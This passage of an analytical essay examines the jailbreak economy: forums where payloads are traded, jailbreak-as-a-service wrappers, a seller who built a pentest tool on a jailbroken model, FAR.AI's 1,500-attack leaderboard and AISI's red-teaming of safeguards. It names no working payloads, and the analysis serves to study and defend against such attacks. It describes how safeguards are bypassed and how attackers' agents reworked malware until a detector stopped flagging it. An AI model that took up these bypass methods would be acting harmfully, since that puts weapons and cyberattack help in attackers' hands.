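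The trade also seems to have become more organised. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a firm that tracks threats across online platforms, said that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, improve them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He said they use X mostly for promotion, posting links to the Discord groups, though he called this part more his interpretation than a finding from the data. If he is right about the rest, 4chan and Discord give developers the best chance of learning about a method before anyone sells it.

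The amount of talk about jailbreaks is a poor measure of their danger. Many participants are hobbyists, and breaking a company's usage policy can be legal and harmless. Sellers also have reason to exaggerate. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* records alleged jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after their release in June 2026, but these are unverified claims by people who wanted attention or money.

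### Selling access instead of text

A payload is hard to sell because the first buyer can copy it for everyone else. A seller can avoid this by keeping the text on a server and charging for access. The customer types an ordinary request, and the seller's software adds the payload, sends both to the model and returns the answer.

In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found such services on sale under the name WormGPT. The original WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals, had reportedly shut down in 2023. According to Hackread's *WormGPT Makes a Comeback Using Jailbroken Grok and Mixtral Models*, the new versions ran on models from xAI and the French company Mistral. Red Hot Cyber's *“Jailbreak as a Service” is Coming* (2025) gives a price of 60 euros a month and describes one version as a wrapper that sends requests to the ordinary Grok model with specially written standing instructions.

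Such a service is even easier to use than a pasteable payload, since the customer may not know that it relies on a jailbreak. If the developer blocks the jailbreak, the seller can replace it without telling anyone. But the seller needs continuous access to the model, which the developer can cut off.

Microsoft used this weakness against a group it calls Storm-2139. In December 2024 it sued in a US federal court, alleging that the group had collected login credentials that customers had exposed online, used them to enter accounts with AI services, and altered what those services would produce. The group then allegedly resold access with instructions for making forbidden content, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sorted the participants into creators who made the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. In February 2025 it named four alleged members,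 in Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

Microsoft could disrupt this business by revoking the stolen credentials and using a court order to seize a website the group relied on, without finding every copy of a text. Neither measure would have worked against a payload that people were sharing and using through their own accounts.

### Trim's three months

Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, follows a single seller from free advice to a product. Maor heads threat intelligence at Cato Networks. On March 13, 2026, a newcomer who called himself Trim posted a guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus on a Russian-language crime forum. He said he wanted to earn the other members' trust and wasn't selling anything. (Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* dates the post to March 31, but Cato found it, so its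 date is more likely to be right.)

Trim returned on June 21 with AI Pentest Checker, which scans websites for security weaknesses. It combined Claude Opus 4.8 and a second AI model with 14 conventional scanning tools, and he said it could assess a site and produce a report in under ten minutes.

The details Maor gives are more modest than his description of this as a commercially deployed platform. Trim was offering free access to the first fifty testers and looking for partners to help him make money. Maor reports no paying customers or victims. Trim claimed that one of his methods works 90% of the time. That claim has about as much support as Zwaan's similar figure for the Freedom Seed, although another forum member vouched for Trim's methods. The 14 scanning tools are useful without a language model, so it is hard to tell how much the jailbroken Claude added.

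Maor also attaches great importance to Trim's claim that he adapted Fable 5's leaked standing instructions, which Maor describes as the main thing that tells the model what it must never do. That description is probably wrong, because most of Fable 5's protection comes from safety training and separate classifiers, which don't leak along with the instructions. Copying the instructions to Opus 4.8 also doesn't give that model Fable 5's abilities.

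The case is still good evidence that Trim faced few obstacles. He went from a guide to a product in 100 days, using Claude access that he said he bought on the black market for $4. He also didn't depend on Claude, since his guide listed other models to try when Claude refused, including an open-weight model with its restrictions removed.

### Dividing the cost of discovery

People who share a payload also share the cost of discovering it. If discovery takes *D* minutes, *N* people share the result and each of them spends *u* minutes using it, the average time per person is

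*D*/*N* + *u*

Zwaan's figures give a rough illustration. With *D* = 480 (his first eight-hour session), *u* = 15 (the time he later needed) and 100 people, the average is 4.8 + 15, or about 20 minutes each:

| People sharing the payload | Average time per person |
|---|---|
| 1 | 495 minutes |
| 10 | 63 minutes |
| 100 | 20 minutes |
| 1,000 | 15 minutes |

Nobody has measured this for a real group. The fifteen minutes are also Zwaan's own time, and a stranger might need more or less.

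Once about a hundred people share the text, the work of discovering it hardly matters compared with the time each person spends using it. That time can be much longer if the payload is unreliable. If it works on one attempt in five and each attempt takes fifteen minutes, the average user needs 75 minutes.

Models can become much harder to break without adding much work for attackers who share jailbreaks. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from ten minutes to seven hours on some models within six months. An attacker working alone would therefore need 42 times as long to find one. But if a group of 100 shared the jailbreak and each member spent fifteen minutes using it, the average time per member, including the time spent finding it, would rise only from about 15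 minutes to about 19.

Making a payload take seven hours to develop instead of ten minutes still helps, because fewer people will persist that long and so fewer payloads will exist to share. Whenever the developer blocks one, somebody has to work for hours again to replace it.

### Why some attackers don't share

Wide sharing also makes a payload easier to detect. In the FAR.AI study *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) took ideas from public jailbreaks but mostly rewrote them. They expected exact copies to work less well once developers had patched widely shared attacks.

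Suppose each use of a payload has a 1% chance of leading the developer to find and block it. The payload will then last for 100 uses on average, however many people use it. That is more than three months if one person uses it once a day, but only about a day if 100 people do. The 1% is invented, and real detection is less regular, but the trade-off between how many people use a payload and how long it lasts doesn't depend on the exact number.

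An attacker with a long project therefore has a good reason to keep a working method private. Someone who wants a reputation has a reason to publish, as Trim did in March, even though Anthropic can also read the forum post. A seller who keeps the text on a server gets some of the benefits of both secrecy and publication, because many customers can use the text without anyone leaking it.

As a result, the jailbreaks that researchers find on public forums are probably not the best ones in use. If a search of those forums turns up nothing that works on a particular model, that is only weak evidence that nobody has broken it.

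### 1,500 attacks on four models

The FAR.AI study estimates the cost of finding working attacks for an attacker who starts with mostly public material. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online communities. Software combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations by hand. The team tried all 1,500 on the leading models of four companies.

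The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the team tested in three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half of a domain's requests, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it did so again, on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least three quarters of the full set in at least one domain.

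| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Total | Average search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in several domains.

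Most of this advantage came from knowing which techniques to include. The expert kept returning to a small set that worked well, and exploited the same weak points that the random search had found. This knowledge is easy to share, so a short list of good combinations might give a beginner much of the expert's advantage. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, adds that a person could find some of the building blocks in about fifteen minutes with a search engine. Choosing and combining them well would take longer.

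### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 are averages, calculated by dividing the money spent on the random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the jailbreaks were variations on the same idea, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. That estimate is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

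The choice of method can change which domain looks weakest. FAR.AI's announcement says an attacker could break Grok's cyber safeguards for $24, the lowest price of any domain. By the second estimate, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The models rank in the same order under both methods. Neither figure is a market price, and both assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which would cost far more than $58 to build.

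The $14,200 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a statistical bound. If universal jailbreaks exist among attacks of this type, finding one by random search would probably cost more than that on average. None of 1,000 random attacks succeeded, but up to about 0.3% of such attacks might still work. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so 0.3% would be some 300,000 working attacks.

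None of the four models had a universal jailbreak in biology, but the grader may have missed one. GPT-5.4 mini scored each answer in three separate ways, and an attack succeeded only if the answer passed all three checks. Compared with human labels, this method rarely counted a failure as a success, but it missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks. If it missed a third of the successful answers to every attack, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak.

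The miss rate must vary between attacks, since the same test found ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. Even so, the zeros for Grok 4.5 and Gemini are weaker evidence than the zeros in the other domains. An expert judged some of the biology answers that Barton-Cooper got from Gemini and Grok models to be detailed and actionable. FAR.AI's announcement also says that an attack developed for $58 drew harmful information from Grok in every domain. That is hard to reconcile with the technical report unless the announcement uses a looser standard for biology.

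The graders checked whether the answers were specific and relevant, but nobody checked whether they were correct.

### The Minimal Standard

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the results. Version 1.0 requires safeguards that stop every known or easily found attack built from the listed techniques from reliably getting usable help with the five kinds of harm. Timm and colleagues argue that every developer can meet this standard, because others already use the necessary defences in their products and have described them publicly. These defences include input and output classifiers, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and probes of its internal activity.

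A model that fails the standard lacks protection that competitors already have. Version 1.0 leaves out every method that adapts an attack to the target's replies, so a skilled attacker may still find it easy to break a model that passes. This version also covers only a few subjects. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems and use it to decide which models need closer testing.

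The standard is well suited to shared payloads because it covers roughly what a person without much skill could collect and reuse. Developers might train their models to resist the published list and improve very little against anything else. FAR.AI plans to add techniques over time and withholds the details of successful attacks from the public version. Both measures should help.

The July results will also go out of date. FAR.AI intends to update its leaderboard with each major release, and both models that resisted every attack already have successors.

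### What skilled testers found

None of FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI broke the model's cyber safeguards in every round of testing described in its system card, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and safeguards. AISI found universal jailbreaks, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks in which the model discovered vulnerabilities and developed exploits on its own, and they appeared to leave its hacking abilities intact.

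Unlike criminals, AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, and could see immediately whether a classifier had flagged an attempt. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

The two results are compatible because FAR.AI tested fixed attacks on the public product, whereas AISI's experts could study the defences and work around them. OpenAI also kept changing those defences between rounds. A failed search with basic tools is therefore weak evidence about what a skilled team could do.

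FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either. AISI needed six hours to develop one that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

OpenAI also ran an automated search for universal jailbreaks on GPT-5.6, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single powerful chip. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, that would cost more than $700,000, or about 50 times FAR.AI's lower bound. The best one it found barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of the tasks at first, and on none after OpenAI made further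 changes.

Few criminals could pay for a search like that, but they wouldn't need to if somebody leaked the result.

Tests with fixed attacks can also rank models misleadingly. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared 15 models and found success rates of 2.19% to 64.91% for single-message attacks and 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The success rate against Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast was more than 54 percentage points higher when the attacker could respond to them, but it was lower for three Amazon models. A model that resists pasted payloads may therefore still fail against a persistent attacker, and the reverse also happens.

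### Getting an answer and causing harm

Security companies often say that jailbreaks let people without special skills carry out attacks that once took experts. Cato Networks made a well-known case for this in 2025. Security MEA's *Cato Networks Discovers New LLM Jailbreak Technique* describes how a Cato researcher who had never written malware got ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and DeepSeek to write programs that steal passwords from the Chrome browser.

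Klempner (2026) makes a similar argument about terrorism in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*. A lack of capability has limited extremists more than a lack of motivation, because planning and carrying out a mass-casualty attack requires special knowledge. If AI models supply that knowledge, more of the people who want to cause mass harm will be able to.

The premise is plausible, but getting an answer is only one step towards causing harm. Cato's researcher worked in threat intelligence, so he probably knew what to ask for and how to recognise a working program. A criminal with the same code would still have to get it onto people's computers, collect the passwords and make money from them without being caught. Someone with instructions for a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill.

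A shared payload therefore leads to an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened only if the person who pastes it wants to cause harm, can do everything the model can't do for them, and has no other way of getting the same help.

OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6 covers the second condition in some detail. In biology, the company expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help as problems come up, so it worries more about an attacker who can keep asking than about a single bad answer. In cybersecurity, its most serious scenarios include breaking into industrial control systems and stealing billions from international banks. It thinks that even mid-tier nation states currently lack some of the skill, hardware or money for these. It is also trying to stop moderately skilled individuals and small groups from attacking large numbers of poorly protected targets. OpenAI has since released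 a more capable model, so attackers may already need less skill than they did with GPT-5.6.

The same threat model explains why a reusable payload can be more dangerous than a one-off jailbreak. A serious cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Finding a new trick for each exchange would soon become too slow and expensive, but a universal jailbreak would work for all of them.

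### What documented misuse shows

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It concludes that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. It describes individuals who kept up campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have taken several skilled people. In one case, attackers suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters had AI agents do nearly all of the work, and collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

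The people in these cases, though, had far more skill than someone who pastes a text without understanding it. One of the ShinyHunters suspects ran ten servers to search 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. In another case, a suspected Russian espionage group designed its own AI workflows. When a security product detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

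Stolen access was also important. For about three weeks, one attacker used an AI key stolen from a victim, and attacked other organisations with it. Anthropic adds that publicly available software now reproduces much of the automation that only a suspected state-sponsored group was using in November 2025. A developer that concentrates on jailbreak texts could miss both stolen keys and this software.

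Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so we can't tell from them how many novices tried and failed. In these cases, people still picked the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scams and influence campaigns that all used AI-generated content but achieved very different results, which shows how much can depend on the people involved.

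Only one case in Anthropic's report involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and it was illicit distillation, which means training another model on the original model's answers. This fits the view that strong safeguards deter attackers. But Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the reporting period, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it noticed.

Timm and colleagues cite research on a terrorist group's use of AI and news reports that lone attackers used chatbots to plan shootings and bombings. These cases show that violent people consult AI models, but they don't establish whether those people needed a jailbreak or would have failed without the help.

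The evidence best supports a fairly narrow version of the democratisation claim, which is that AI lets people who already have some skill attack more targets, faster and with fewer helpers. There is little public evidence so far that a pasted payload has turned a complete novice into a dangerous attacker. That could change quickly in cybersecurity, because agents can now carry out many steps that used to require a person.

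### If the best model refuses

An attacker who can't get help from one model can try another. In July 2026, for example, they could give up on Claude Fable 5 and spend a few hundred dollars on Gemini or Grok. When several models can do the same task, the weakest safeguards among them determine how well the public is protected.

Open-weight models make this harder to solve. Davies found them about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, and people who run a model on their own computers can also alter it to remove its tendency to refuse, which is called abliteration. They then need no payload, and no developer can see what they ask. *Guardrails Under Test*, published in CTC Sentinel, a journal on terrorism, proposes that developers should test how well a model resists abliteration before they release it, and that companies hosting such models for others should also have safety obligations.

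Attackers who use an open-weight model instead of jailbreaking a closed one give up some capability. AISI and its US counterpart found that the open-weight Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models in cybersecurity. A payload for one of those closed models adds very little capability for someone who wants a phishing email or simple malware, but it could add a lot for someone looking for unknown flaws in well-protected software, where the best models are far ahead of most alternatives.

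Gleave spent years doubting that anyone could build effective defences against people determined to misuse AI. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he is now relatively optimistic that careful deployment of closed models can contain the worst misuse, largely because developers have learned to monitor a model's reasoning and internal activity. Those methods work only while the developer runs the model. Once an open-weight model can do what Fable 5 does today, an attacker can download it and use it without needing a jailbreak.
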